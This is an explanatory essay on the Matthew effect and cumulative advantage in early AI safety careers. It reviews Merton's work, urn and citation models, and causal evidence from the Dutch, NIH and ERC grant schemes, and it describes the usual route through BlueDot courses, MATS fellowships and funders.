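# Cumulative advantage and the Matthew effect in early AI safety careers

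## What the Matthew effect is and how people enter AI safety

The Matthew effect is the tendency of people who already have recognition to get more of it than others do for work of the same quality. Sociologists first described it among scientists, but it is relevant to any career in which people cite one success when applying for the next. Such careers are common in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. For example, someone might complete a fellowship, then find a mentor, then win a grant. The fellowship may have helped them win the grant, either because its name impressed the reviewers or because three paid months of research made them better at it. Or they may have won both because of the same strengths, and would have won the grant anyway. This last explanation is called sorting on ability, and all three would produce the same list of successes.

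### Merton's definition and where it came from

The sociologist Robert K. Merton of Columbia University named the Matthew effect in January 1968. *The Matthew Effect in Science* defined it as "the accruing of greater increments of recognition" to scientists of high repute for particular contributions, and the withholding of that recognition from scientists who have yet to make a name. The name comes from the Gospel of Matthew, where "unto every one that hath shall be given, and he shall have abundance", while those who have little lose even that.

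Merton's main evidence was a set of long interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States, which Harriet Zuckerman conducted in the early 1960s for her doctorate at Columbia. The laureates repeatedly complained that famous scientists get too much of the credit. A physicist told her that the world "tends to give the credit to already famous people". A chemist said that readers remembered his name on a joint paper and forgot the others. Another laureate put his name last to give his collaborators a bit more glory, but expected readers to credit him with the whole paper anyway. Merton gave this testimony extra weight because it came from people who benefited, though it consists of the recollections of a small group of winners.

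When Merton reprinted the paper in 1973, he wrote that he had drawn so heavily on Zuckerman's material that the paper should have carried both their names. People still cite it as his alone, which is arguably an example of the Matthew effect.

In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton specified that the Matthew effect requires unequal credit for work that is the same or nearly the same. Without that condition, the claim would be the unremarkable one that better scientists get more credit. He thought two situations came close to meeting the condition: full collaboration on a joint paper, and independent discovery of the same thing by people of different rank.

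Some of his cases meet it better than others. Lord Rayleigh's name was once left off a manuscript under review at the British Association for the Advancement of Science, and the committee rejected the paper as the work of a crank. When they learned who had written it, they decided it had merit. This is close to an experiment, but it involves only one paper, and Merton conceded that almost nobody knew how often editors and referees behave this way.

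Merton also quotes a case from the biologists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby, who published two joint papers back to back in the same journal issue and alternated the order of their names. The paper with Lewontin's name first received about 525 citations and the other about 310, which they attributed to Lewontin being better known among the geneticists who read them. However, the more-cited paper gave the results and the other described a method, so readers also had a reason unrelated to fame to cite the results paper more.

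Stephen Cole, a sociologist in Merton's group, studied the effect more systematically among American physicists. Among papers of roughly equal quality, he found that those by physicists with higher reputations gathered citations faster in the year after publication. Merton describes the advantage as modest. But Cole measured quality by later citations, which reputation may also raise. If it does, the eminent physicists' papers were probably weaker than the ones he treated as their equals.

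Part of the Matthew effect arises without anyone meaning to be unfair, because people with too much to read use names as a filter. Merton cites an estimate that any one chemist reads about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals, and an American Psychological Association study in which the author's identity was behind 15 to 23 percent of psychologists' choices of what to read. He thought this filtering could even help science by getting important findings noticed sooner, while disadvantaging the junior people who made some of them. People selecting from a pile of applications are in much the same position as those chemists.

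### Extra credit, extra resources and plain inequality

People use "Matthew effect" for several different things, and the differences matter for what one would do about it.

Suppose two equally able people apply for a fellowship and only one gets it. A year later, they submit equally good research proposals, and reviewers score the former fellow's higher because of the fellowship. This extra credit for the same work is the Matthew effect in the narrow sense in which Merton coined the term.

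Now suppose instead that the fellow spent the year with a good mentor and plenty of computing power, while the other applicant spent it in an unrelated job. The fellow's proposal is now better, and reviewers who know nothing about the fellowship would rightly prefer it. The fellowship still caused the second success, through the resources that came with it. Merton described how recognition brings scientists larger facilities, which let them do more. He called the general process cumulative advantage. In his 1988 paper, the term describes how early differences in trained capacity, position and resources bring further advantages, so that gaps widen until some opposing process limits them. He thought the head start could come from ability or from chance.

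Schools and universities reward people who are good for their age, while those who look ordinary at the same age get less support and may come to believe they are ordinary. Merton cites a sample of 120 university physicists in which thirty started slowly and five of those thirty later became highly productive. He says that whether five is few or many is a matter of judgment. No such sample can include people who would have become highly productive later but left the field first.

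Unequal outcomes can arise without cumulative advantage. In many disciplines, about 5 or 6 percent of the scientists who publish write about half the papers. According to Merton, six American universities produced 22 percent of the doctorates in the physical and biological sciences and 69 percent of the doctorate-holders who went on to win Nobel prizes. Those universities may have helped their students become laureates, or they may have been good at admitting people who would have become laureates anywhere. The percentages don't distinguish between these explanations, and formal models of compounding advantage and of fixed ability can produce much the same distribution of outcomes.

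If the pattern comes from people getting extra credit for their reputation, hiding names from reviewers should help. If it comes from early resources, blind review would change little, but adding places might change a lot. If it comes entirely from sorting on ability, the selectors are choosing well.

### How researchers separate cause from selection

The French Academy has forty seats, and Descartes, Molière and Rousseau never held one. Merton used the phrase "the forty-first chair" for the position of people who are as good as the members but have no seat. Any body with a fixed number of places leaves some of these people out. Researchers can estimate the effect of an award by comparing the people who received it with similar people who didn't, and they have four main ways of finding that second group.

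Random assignment is the cleanest way to measure an award's effect. When a funder draws lots among the applicants, winners and losers differ only by chance in talent, drive and everything else, measured or not. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the award caused the difference. Funders seldom agree to a lottery for every applicant, but a partial lottery among only those whom reviewers cannot reliably separate works the same way for that group. Experimenters can also randomise the name instead of the award, by sending reviewers the same paper under a famous or an unknown author. This deliberately repeats what happened to Rayleigh by accident, and it measures only the extra credit that a famous name brings.

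A cut-off comparison, which economists call regression discontinuity, sets applicants just above the selection line against those just below it. Suppose a panel scores applicants out of 100 and funds everyone from 80 up. Applicants at 81 and 79 are probably much alike, because panels cannot score that finely, so researchers compare how they are doing some years later. The result applies only near the line, and is weak evidence of what the award did for an applicant at 97. The method breaks down if panel members nudge their favourites over the line. It also measures the effect of the award as a whole, so it cannot separate the effects of the money, the status and the boost to confidence.

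In a matched comparison, researchers pair each recipient with a similar person who did not get the award, using earlier publications, degree, institution and whatever else is on record. They need neither scores nor a lottery, so this is often the only option where records are thin. It is also the weakest of the four methods, because selectors who interviewed the applicants may have noticed signs of ability that are not on a CV. Researchers would then mistake part of the difference in ability for an effect of the award.

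A prestige shock is a sudden award or appointment that raises someone's status without changing their past work. If a scientist wins a famous prize and one of their older papers then draws more citations than similar papers by scientists who did not win, readers have changed how they treat the paper, since the paper itself is the same. Some of the extra citations may still be deserved, because a prize can also lead readers to a good paper they had overlooked.

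There is little causal evidence on cumulative advantage in AI safety, where programmes mostly publish descriptions of their selection and counts of what alumni do. Most of the causal evidence comes from studies of academic scientists, who typically apply for multi-year grants in old disciplines. Newcomers to AI safety apply for fellowships of a few months in a young field with few employers. An effect found among the scientists may well exist among the newcomers too, but there is no good reason to expect it to be the same size.

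### The usual steps into AI safety

People usually enter AI safety by taking an introductory course, doing a fellowship, getting a reference from their mentor there, and then finding a job. Sometimes they get a grant for independent work before the job. People also skip steps and take them out of order.

Many people take their course with BlueDot Impact, a London-based nonprofit that started in 2022 and says it has trained over 5,000 people. They usually start with *AGI Strategy*, which takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour course, taught online in small groups, for people with a background in machine learning, mathematics or a similar field. BlueDot also teaches governance and biosecurity, and Landes (2026) tells local groups in *Running Versions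 of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* that they can run their own versions largely without permission. Taking a course is easy and many people can do it at once, so on its own it probably confers little status.

A first step in AI safety can help people get into later programmes. ML4Good (2026), which runs residential bootcamps of eight or nine days for about twenty people in Britain and France, looks for applicants who have already taken a step such as a BlueDot course or a university group. The organisers may be checking that applicants are serious, and the course may teach something that makes the bootcamp more useful.

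A fellowship in AI safety is a paid, mentored research programme that usually lasts a few months. MATS, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, runs one of the largest and moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. Its next cohort runs for twelve weeks, from January to April 2027. MATS offers those fellows a $6,400 monthly stipend, housing, meals, travel, and up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical projects. Mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, among others.

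Applicants first choose broad research tracks. Those who advance then apply to as many streams as they like, each run by a mentor or mentor team with its own research agenda. The page for MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme compares this to applying to PhD supervisors. Streams may also require interviews, coding tests or work tests. Each fellow meets a mentor for at least an hour a week and has a research manager, who helps with grant applications among other things. Fellows can then apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funding at $7,680 a month. Only fellows can apply for this extension, so cumulative advantage is part of the design. MATS has a reason for this restriction, because its staff and mentors have by then watched the fellows work for months.

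A mentor's reference is harder to classify. MATS lists reference checks among the later stages of its admissions, and its staff send referees a form with their own questions instead of asking for a letter. A referee who has supervised the applicant's research can answer those questions in detail, which gives real information about ability. A famous referee may also sway the reader by name alone. Working with famous people can even hurt a junior researcher: one of Zuckerman's laureates told her that when a candidate has published only with well-known people, hiring committees wonder how much of the work was the candidate's own. If the candidate then does good independent work, though, others think more highly of the earlier papers, and Merton thought the old connection could end up an asset.

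Some people then seek funding to work independently. The largest source is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, was open to individuals as well as organisations. But according to the *AI safety funder bulletin* of summer 2026, Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research rather than through applications. This may disadvantage unknown researchers, because staff can only look into people and projects they have come across. On a smaller scale, BlueDot Impact had given out $50,000 in rapid grants and wanted to triple that, according to a post listed in its *Sitemap* (2026).

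Coefficient Giving also pays for much of the rest of the route. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists 2025 donations of about $15.5 million from Coefficient Giving and about $4.6 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. The funder's list includes $2,344,072 from Open Philanthropy for the 2025 AI fellowships of ERA, a programme in Cambridge, England. BlueDot received $2,468,511 over two years from August 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*, a third-party copy of the record. Someone can therefore take a course, hold a fellowship and win a grant all funded by the same source. These records contain no sign of favouritism, but the selectors at successive steps may be less independent of each other than they appear.

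The jobs at the end of this path are at AI companies, nonprofit research groups such as Redwood Research, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Several of these employers also supply the fellowship mentors, so a fellow may spend three months working for someone whose colleagues later review their job application. In August 2026 MATS added a further step, a residency of 6 to 24 months for up to thirty people a year who already have a substantial body of work. One track is open to MATS alumni who cannot currently join a leading AI company.

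## How compounding works and why it resembles differences in ability

Compounding means that one success raises the chance of the next. In models, people who start out identical and benefit from their wins can leave the same record of successes and failures as people who differ in ability and gain nothing from winning. The evidence for this comes from mathematics, simulations, academic citation records and one experiment with music downloads, and none of it comes from AI safety.

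### The Pólya urn

A Pólya urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Balls are drawn at random, one at a time, and each is put back along with another of the same colour. The urn can stand for one person's career, with a red draw for a successful application and a blue draw for a failed one.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and one blue, and the expected share of red stays at 2/3 however many draws follow. The next draw is red with probability 2/3, which raises the share to 3/4, and blue with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 1/2. These outcomes average to 2/3, and the same calculation works at every later step. One lucky draw at the start therefore raises the expected final share of red from 1/2 to 2/3. Even so, in the long run about a quarter of the urns that begin with a red draw end up mostly blue.

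Early draws matter most. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, one more changes the share by less than a percentage point.

The urns end up very unequal. After ten draws, an urn is equally likely to have produced any number of reds from zero to ten. If 1,100 people had careers that worked this way, about 100 would succeed all ten times and about 100 would never succeed. If each success depended on a fair coin flip instead, only about one person would succeed all ten times. Most observers would mistakenly call the 100 constant winners talented.

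Now suppose there is no compounding, and each person has a fixed success rate, with every rate between 0 and 100 percent equally common. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2025) uses an old theorem to show that these people produce each possible record with the same probability as the urns. For example, the urn produces success, success, failure with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, which is 1/12. Among people with fixed rates, the probability is the average of p × p × (1 − p) over all values of p, which is 1/3 − 1/4, or 1/12 again. The order doesn't matter, so failure, success, success also has a probability of 1/12 in both cases. Since each record has the same probability under both explanations, no statistical test on the records can distinguish between them, however many people or rounds the data include.

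### Two worlds with the same data

A smaller example with more realistic odds shows the same thing. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a first award and all of them later apply for a second.

In World A, winning does not affect an applicant's later chances. Half of the 1,000 applicants are strong and win 50% of the time, while the other half win 5% of the time. In the first round, 250 strong applicants and 25 weak ones win. About 126 of these 275 winners, or 46%, win again in the second round. The 725 losers include 250 strong applicants who were unlucky, and about 149 of the 725, or 21%, win in the second round. First-round winners do more than twice as well as losers because most of them were already strong.

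In World B, all 1,000 applicants are equally good and have a 27.5% chance of winning the first round. Winning raises a person's chance in the second round to 46%, and losing lowers it to 21%. So 275 people win the first round, about 126 of them win again, and about 149 of the losers win the second round. An observer who has only the results would see the same numbers as in World A.

A third round wouldn't show which world we are in. In World A, the third-round success rate would be about 50% for people who had won twice, 43% for those who had won once and 15% for those who had lost twice. But World B could produce the same rates if each person's record of wins and losses set their odds in the next round. More rounds can rule out a particular version of compounding, such as one in which only the latest result matters, but not compounding in general.

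Now suppose the funder draws lots for the first award. In World A, the lottery's winners and losers are each half strong and half weak, so both groups win 27.5% of the time in the second round. In World B, the lottery winners still gain from having won.

| Success rate in the second round | World A: unequal ability, no compounding | World B: equal ability, compounding |
|---|---|---|
| Won the first award on application | 46% | 46% |
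| Lost on application | 21% | 21% |
| Won the first award by lottery | 27.5% | 46% |
| Lost the lottery | 27.5% | 21% |

Real gaps presumably reflect both compounding and differences in ability. If winners and losers differed by 25 points under ordinary selection and by 10 points under a lottery, compounding would explain roughly 10 of the 25. A lottery might understate the effect of status, because later reviewers who know that someone won by chance may give them less credit for winning. It would still capture the effects of money and mentoring.

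In World B, selectors prefer past winners, so they keep giving awards to people who started out no better than those they reject. Funding more first awards would improve the recipients' later chances in World B but not in World A.

A model of cumulative advantage can fit data well even when early success did not cause later success. In MusicLab, an online experiment, people could listen to 48 unfamiliar rock songs and download the ones they liked. The experimenters split participants into nine groups. Eight groups could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The ninth could not, so its early downloads could not have caused later ones. *Inferring Cumulative Advantage from Longitudinal Records* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2023) fitted an urn model, in which each download makes further downloads of that song more likely, to the ninth group's data. The model matched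 the data very well, and only the design of the experiment shows that it is wrong.

They also proved a general version of the result. For any model in which people differ by a fixed talent plus luck, some compounding model without talent produces the same records. The reverse is also true if the effect of the fixed differences can change over time, but the hidden variable in that proof need not behave like talent in any ordinary sense. The proofs concern only records of success, so an independent measure of ability from before the first award could still help distinguish talent from compounding. Without such a measure, they recommend experiments and natural experiments, such as the cut-off comparisons introduced earlier.

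### Growth within a career and inequality within a cohort

In the Pólya urn, failures compound as well as successes. Price (1976), in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, changed this so that a success still raises the chance of another, but a failure leaves it unchanged. He was mainly interested in citations, and a month without citations does not put off a paper's later readers. If the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, drawing blue leaves the chance of red at 1/2 instead of cutting it to 1/3. Price showed that this produces the lopsided distributions common in citation counts, with many small numbers and a few very large ones.

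Whether Price's model or the urn suits a job applicant depends on whether a rejection hurts their later chances. People don't list rejections on a CV, so the next reviewer sees only the successes, as in Price's model. But a rejected applicant may lose confidence or take an unrelated job, and then failure compounds too, as in the urn.

In a related model, the contagious Poisson process, a scientist starts at some publishing rate and each new paper adds a fixed amount to it. If the rate starts at one paper a year and each paper adds a tenth of a paper a year, the scientist is publishing two a year after ten papers. Gelastopoulos and colleagues found a counterpart in which publications don't compound. Scientists start with different personal rates, and everyone's rate grows by about 10% a year with career age, whether or not they publish anything. The two models again produce indistinguishable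 publication records.

Whether compounding makes a cohort more unequal over time depends on how one measures inequality. In the example above, scientists average 6.5 papers after five years, with a standard deviation of 3.3, and 64 papers after twenty years, with a standard deviation of 22. The absolute gaps grow almost sevenfold, but the standard deviation falls from about half of the average to about a third. Relative inequality falls because chance makes a big relative difference when everyone has only a few papers. For it to grow instead, something else has to happen too, such as some people's advantage compounding faster than others'.

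Allison, Long and Krauze (1982), in *Cumulative Advantage and Inequality in Science*, measured inequality within cohorts of biochemists and chemists who had started out together, rather than treating scientists of different ages as one generation. Inequality grew with age for the number of publications, but not for the number of citations to all of a scientist's earlier work. Citations are closer to what Merton meant by recognition, so the citation result is mild evidence against the idea that recognition alone keeps increasing inequality. It is only mild because compounding doesn't require relative inequality to rise. The growing inequality in publications doesn't prove compounding either, since it would also appear if some people lost interest in research and others never did.

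Sociologists also use "cumulative advantage" for a lasting advantage that members of one group have over everyone else. Suppose graduates of a famous university get one extra job interview every year, whatever they have achieved so far. The gap in total interviews grows each year even though no interview leads to another. In the compounding models, growth depends on a person's current level, so two people with the same record have the same prospects wherever they came from. A first award can help an outsider catch up if compounding is the problem, but if the problem is a lasting group advantage, the outsider will start falling behind again after the award. In data on individuals, a group advantage would look like a fixed personal difference, although it has nothing to do with ability.

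### The case for lasting differences between people

The best-known evidence for fixed personal differences comes from Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. They counted the citations that papers by scientists in seven disciplines had after ten years, and found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. The pattern stayed the same when they shuffled each scientist's papers into a random order. Frank Wilczek won the Nobel Prize in Physics for his first paper, while John Fenn won the chemistry prize for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

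They also found that papers written after a scientist's biggest hit did no better on average than those written before it. This is evidence against the simplest form of compounding, in which one famous paper brings more citations to everything its author writes next.

Sinatra and colleagues then tested whether scientists differ in anything besides how much they publish. If every paper drew its citations at random from the same pool, a scientist's best paper would depend only on luck and on how many papers they wrote. The data didn't fit this model, because papers with very high citation counts tended to come from people whose other papers were also well cited. So the team proposed that a paper's citations equal a personal factor, Q, multiplied by luck, which is drawn anew for each paper. Q stays the same throughout a career.

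On a logarithmic scale, they estimated a variance of 0.93 for luck and 0.21 for Q, so Q accounts for only about 18% of the variation between individual papers. But luck averages out over many papers and Q does not, so Q accounts for about 53% of the variation in people's average results after five papers, and about 82% after twenty. Applicants for a first fellowship may have one paper or none. Even if Q measures ability, their publication record mostly reflects luck, and selectors have to learn about ability in some other way.

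However, Q may not measure ability. Sinatra and colleagues describe it as a scientist's capacity to use available knowledge, but calculated it from citations. According to the formula in the survey *Author Impact* (2020), a scientist's Q is their average log citations per paper, rescaled. Anything that steadily raises someone's citations therefore raises their Q, including a fashionable subfield, a famous adviser or an existing reputation.

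*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) showed that a model in which scientists don't differ in ability could produce similar patterns. Simkin had earlier estimated from the spread of misprints that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. In his simulation, 1,000 scientists each publish 25 papers of no particular merit, and people are more likely to copy a citation if its author already has many citations. Some scientist had three of the 25 most-cited papers in over half of the runs, compared with about 0.2% of cases under pure chance. Simkin also argued that Sinatra and colleagues had miscalculated the curve for the model without ability, which made their own model look better by comparison.

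Simkin's simulation shows only that reputation could explain the pattern. The match is rough, and he had to add some self-citation to improve it. He also found that 6 of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize in mathematics were on a list of highly cited scientists that included under 1% of mathematicians. He admitted that this couldn't have happened if citation were completely random.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues built a counterpart to the Q model that fits the data exactly as well. In it, all scientists start identical. The expected log citations of a scientist's next paper are a weighted average of how their earlier papers did and a starting value that everyone shares. With the variances that Sinatra and colleagues estimated, the starting value carries as much weight as about 4.4 papers. A lucky first paper therefore noticeably affects the second, while a lucky thirtieth hardly changes anything.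 Because the records match those of the Q model, the best paper is still equally likely to come at any point, and there is still no jump after it. So the random timing of the best paper rules out a sudden gain from one big hit but doesn't rule out gradual compounding.

The Q model does have the advantage of being simpler. In its counterpart, the element of chance has to shrink slightly with every paper, for no obvious reason. Gelastopoulos and colleagues conceded this in 2023, but by 2025 they argued that simplicity is hard to use as a test in practice. They also accept that lasting differences and compounding both play some part in scientific careers. That seems right, but citation records can't show how large each part is.

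### What *Talent vs Luck* assumes

Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda (2018) reached a much stronger conclusion in *Talent vs Luck*, that the most talented people almost never become the most successful. Their evidence is a simulation of 1,000 people, who each started with 10 units of capital and whose talent scores had an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 40 simulated years, lucky and unlucky events moved around at random and sometimes hit someone. A lucky event doubled the person's capital with a probability equal to their talent, and an unlucky event halved it whatever their talent.

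In one run, the richest person had a talent of 0.61 and finished with 2,560 units, while the most talented person, at 0.89, finished with 0.625 units. Over 100 runs, the richest person had a talent above 0.8 only 3% of the time.

Much of this follows directly from the rules. Talent cannot attract lucky events or prevent unlucky ones. Most people's talent is between 0.5 and 0.7, so someone well above average makes use of a lucky event 70% of the time, compared to 60% for an average person. Each doubling or halving applies to everything a person has so far, so a run of eight doublings turns 10 units into 2,560. Because differences in talent are small and differences in luck are huge, the person at the very top will nearly always be very lucky.

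The model also has few very talented people (only about 2% of the population has a talent above 0.8), so it isn't surprising that they rarely come first. Pluchino and colleagues acknowledge that moderately talented people do well partly because there are so many of them. But they also treat the bell-shaped spread of talent among the winners as proof that luck matters more than talent, arguing that the curve would otherwise keep rising with talent. The curve shows how talented the winners are, not how likely a person of a given talent is to win. Across 10,000 runs, the winners had an average talent of 0.667, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Comparing this with the whole population implies that someone with a talent of 0.8 is about three times as likely to come first as someone with a talent of 0.6. The most talented people also finished with more capital on average, 63 units to 33.

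Pluchino and colleagues used the model to compare ways of funding research, scoring each by the share of people with talent above 0.7 who finished with more than their original 10 units. Giving everyone 5 units every five years raised this share from 32% to 94%, while spending the same total on the most successful quarter raised it to only 44%. The scoring matters a lot here, because the equal scheme gives each person 40 units over a career, four times the threshold. A funder who cared about the best discoveries instead of how many people pass a threshold would need a different test.

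The simulation also leaves out one form of compounding, since a success makes the next gain larger but no more likely. It is useful for showing that modest differences in talent can go with vast differences in outcome, but it can't show how much luck matters in real careers, because the answer depends on numbers that Pluchino and colleagues chose. Sinatra and colleagues at least estimated the share of luck from data.

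### Where compounding could happen

None of these models includes a mechanism by which a win would raise someone's later chances. Research careers have at least five plausible mechanisms, and each would call for a different response.

People who win a first award may do better later simply because they apply for more things. Suppose every application has a 20% chance of success, and the winner makes four more applications while a discouraged loser makes one. The winner then has a 59% chance of at least one success, compared with 20% for the loser. Reviewers treat both applicants the same in this example, so hiding names would not change the gap. Encouraging rejected applicants to try again might help a lot.

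Reviewers may also score past winners more generously, which is the Matthew effect in the narrow sense. This matters most for proposals near the selection line. If the line is at 80, two extra points are enough for a proposal that would have scored 79 but not for one that would have scored 60. The advantage would add up to much only if past winners were close to the line fairly often.

An award may also lead to better work by paying for time, equipment and supervision. This is probably the least objectionable way for an early advantage to compound, since the field gets better research, though the rejected applicants might have used the same resources equally well.

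People who win something also become more visible. Colleagues mention them when a job comes up, and they hear about openings that are never advertised. The sociologists DiMaggio and Garip argue that social networks multiply individual differences, especially when people mostly know others like themselves. If so, a small early difference in ability or background could become a large difference in opportunities, and compounding and sorting on ability would both shape the same career.

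Finally, an award may keep someone in the field. A person without savings can spend another year on research if they win a grant, but may have to take whatever job is available if they don't. Price's model omits this effect because it assumes that failure carries no penalty. Leaving is a much bigger setback than a lower score on the next application, since someone who has left may never apply again.

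## Winning an early grant

Research funders often keep ranked lists of the applicants they turned down, so grants are one of the few parts of a career where researchers can measure cumulative advantage directly. Most of the evidence is causal, but all of it concerns academic scientists.

The most important study, *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018), compared young scientists in the Netherlands who had applied for the same grant and fell just above or just below the selection line. Over the next eight years, those just above the line received more than twice as much further research funding as those just below it.

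### The Dutch early-career grants

The Dutch Research Council (NWO) runs the main funding scheme for young scientists in the Netherlands. It starts with the Veni, a €250,000 grant for people who have recently finished a PhD, followed by the mid-career Vidi, worth up to €800,000, and the Vici, worth up to €1.5 million. According to the University of Amsterdam, where Bol works, NWO received just over 4,000 proposals between 2002 and 2008. Committees scored the proposals, and NWO funded them strictly from the highest score down.

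Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers. These applicants, just either side of the funding cut-off, had nearly identical scores.

| Outcome | Narrowly missed a Veni | Narrowly won a Veni |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for a Vidi | 40% | 59% |
| Later won a Vidi | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Each percentage is a share of everyone in the group, so the 10% and 26% are out of totals that include people who never applied for a Vidi. The difference in professorships, measured 10 to 16 years after the Veni competition, is less statistically certain than the other two differences.

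Bol and colleagues measured the funding gap by adding up what each person won from the Vidi, the Vici and two European Research Council (ERC) grants, leaving out the Veni itself. Narrow winners were ahead by an average of €40,000 after four years and about €180,000 after eight. The later grants were about the same size in both groups, but more of the winners got one, so a typical winner was not €180,000 ahead. Sixteen extra Vidi grants per hundred people, at the maximum of €800,000 each, would alone add an average of €128,000 per person.

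Bol and colleagues found no significant differences between neighbouring groups anywhere in the ranking except at the line. If the people just above the line were simply a little better than those just below it, people two places apart elsewhere should differ too. The two groups also had similar publication records before the competition.

They also estimated that the €180,000 is 40% of the total funding gap between the best-ranked and worst-ranked applicants, and concluded that the Matthew effect plays a dominant role in creating unequal funding. That conclusion seems too strong, because the other 60% must come from differences across the rest of the ranking, which are too small to detect between neighboring groups but add up. Some of that 60% is probably sorting on ability.

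An earlier study of the same scheme, *Up or out?* (Gerritsen, van der Wiel and Plug, 2013), also used the cut-off and found that a grant made a successful career in science more likely. But six years after applying, winners were ten percentage points less likely to have a permanent contract, and the pattern was the same among people who had stayed in academia. Perhaps the grant let winners carry on in temporary research posts while others had to find permanent jobs. That would fit with more winners becoming professors later, though neither study tested this explanation.

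### Why the winners kept winning

Bol and colleagues tested whether narrow winners did better because the Veni had let them do better research. They compared the two groups' publications, citations and h-index (the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each). Higher-ranked applicants had stronger records both before and after the competition, but none of the three measures jumped at the funding cutoff. So the winners' later success doesn't seem to come from more or better-cited work.

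A large part of the gap arose because people who narrowly missed a Veni were much less likely to apply for a Vidi. Leaving academia or moving abroad didn't explain this. They may have been discouraged, or they may have guessed that a committee would prefer someone who already had a Veni, in which case not applying was sensible.

The table allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. Among people who applied for a Vidi, about 25% of the near misses won (10 out of 40), compared with about 44% of the narrow winners (26 out of 59). If the near misses had applied as often as the winners but kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won a Vidi instead of 10%, closing 5 points of the 16-point gap. If the near misses are first given the winners' success rate, the difference in application rates accounts for about 8 points. Non-application therefore explains roughly a third to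 a half of the gap, and the rest comes from winners doing better when they apply. These figures are rough because the people who chose to apply may not have been equally strong in both groups.

In a Dutch dispute about what the study implies, a reply in the journal ESB objected to the idea that the problem would disappear if unsuccessful applicants just applied more often. It also argued that NWO should stop treating earlier grants as a sign of an applicant's quality. The arithmetic supports the objection, since encouraging people to reapply would help but would probably leave most of the gap.

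It is harder to say why the winners did better when they applied. Bol and colleagues conclude that committees evaluate previous winners more positively, which would be the Matthew effect in the narrow sense. Their evidence is consistent with this, but they did not observe committees scoring the same proposal with and without a Veni on the CV. They acknowledge that the grant may have given winners the time and resources to write a better Vidi proposal, an improvement that wouldn't show up in publications or citations. In that case the committees would be judging the proposals fairly.

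The philosopher of science Krist Vaesen told Chemistry World, in *Award success can mean picking up twice the funding over a decade*, that the study was the first credible evidence of Matthew effects in science funding. He thought funders should award more, smaller grants, since the winners' extra money didn't seem to increase their scientific impact. That is reasonable for applicants near the funding cutoff, but the study can't show what would happen if funders also reduced grants to the top-ranked applicants.

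### What American grants did for publications

*The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examines all applications from 1980 to 2000 for the R01, the standard research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which was worth roughly $1.7 million. Winning one led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. An ordinary regression gave similar results to an instrumental-variable estimate, which relies only on the part of the funding decision that is unrelated to the applicant's own strength.

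Jacob and Lefgren's figure of one extra paper for $1.7 million compares what the winners published with what they would have published if NIH had rejected them. They explain the small difference by pointing out that the market for research funding is competitive, so a good scientist whom NIH turns down can often find the money elsewhere and do much of the same work. If that is right, the grant has little effect on the individual's output even if research money in general is very productive.

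A companion paper, *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (2011), looked at fellowships for people who had recently finished their doctorates. The gain was again about one paper in five years, but this was a 20% increase, because junior scientists publish less. The percentages imply that without the grant, R01 applicants would have published about 14 papers in that time, and fellowship applicants about five. For someone early in their career, one more paper may matter quite a lot at the next application.

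Some evidence also suggests that these fellowships led to later grants. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career in Federally Funded Biomedical Research* used NIH records on people who applied between 1996 and 2008. It estimates that a fellowship raised the chance of winning a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and the chance of winning an R01, a common marker of research independence, by 4.6 to 6.1 points. Unlike in the Dutch study, the early award seems to have brought both more papers and more money, so the later success could partly be a fair response to better work.

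### The European Research Council

The European Research Council (ERC) gives five-year grants to scientists of any nationality who work in participating countries. Its Starting Grants are for younger researchers and its Advanced Grants for established ones. *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant* (Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues, 2023) covers 6,777 applications from 2007 to 2013 that had reached the second round of selection, and follows the applicants' publications for up to nine years.

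At the selection line, they found no significant effect on the number of papers, papers in the top 1% or top 10% of journals, the h-index, or citations relative to similar papers. The one exception was physicists with Starting Grants, who published more and had a higher h-index. They tested 22 combinations of field and grant type, so one or two positive results could easily be chance.

Ghirelli and colleagues also measured later funding by counting the funders that applicants thanked in their papers. Narrow winners acknowledged more grants from the European Union than near misses did, which they call strong evidence for the Matthew effect. But the total number of grants did not differ significantly between the two groups, probably because the near misses had turned to national, regional and university funders.

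I would put less weight on the first of these findings than they do.

A winner's papers acknowledge the ERC grant itself, so winners should be about one EU grant ahead even without a Matthew effect. Ghirelli and colleagues also removed 720 rejected applications from people who won an ERC grant on a later attempt. These were the rejected applicants who had done best at getting EU money, so leaving them out makes the gap between winners and rejected applicants look bigger.

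The count behind the second finding includes grants held by co-authors, and a small university grant counts as much as one worth over a million euros. The near misses may have had as many grants as the winners but much less money.

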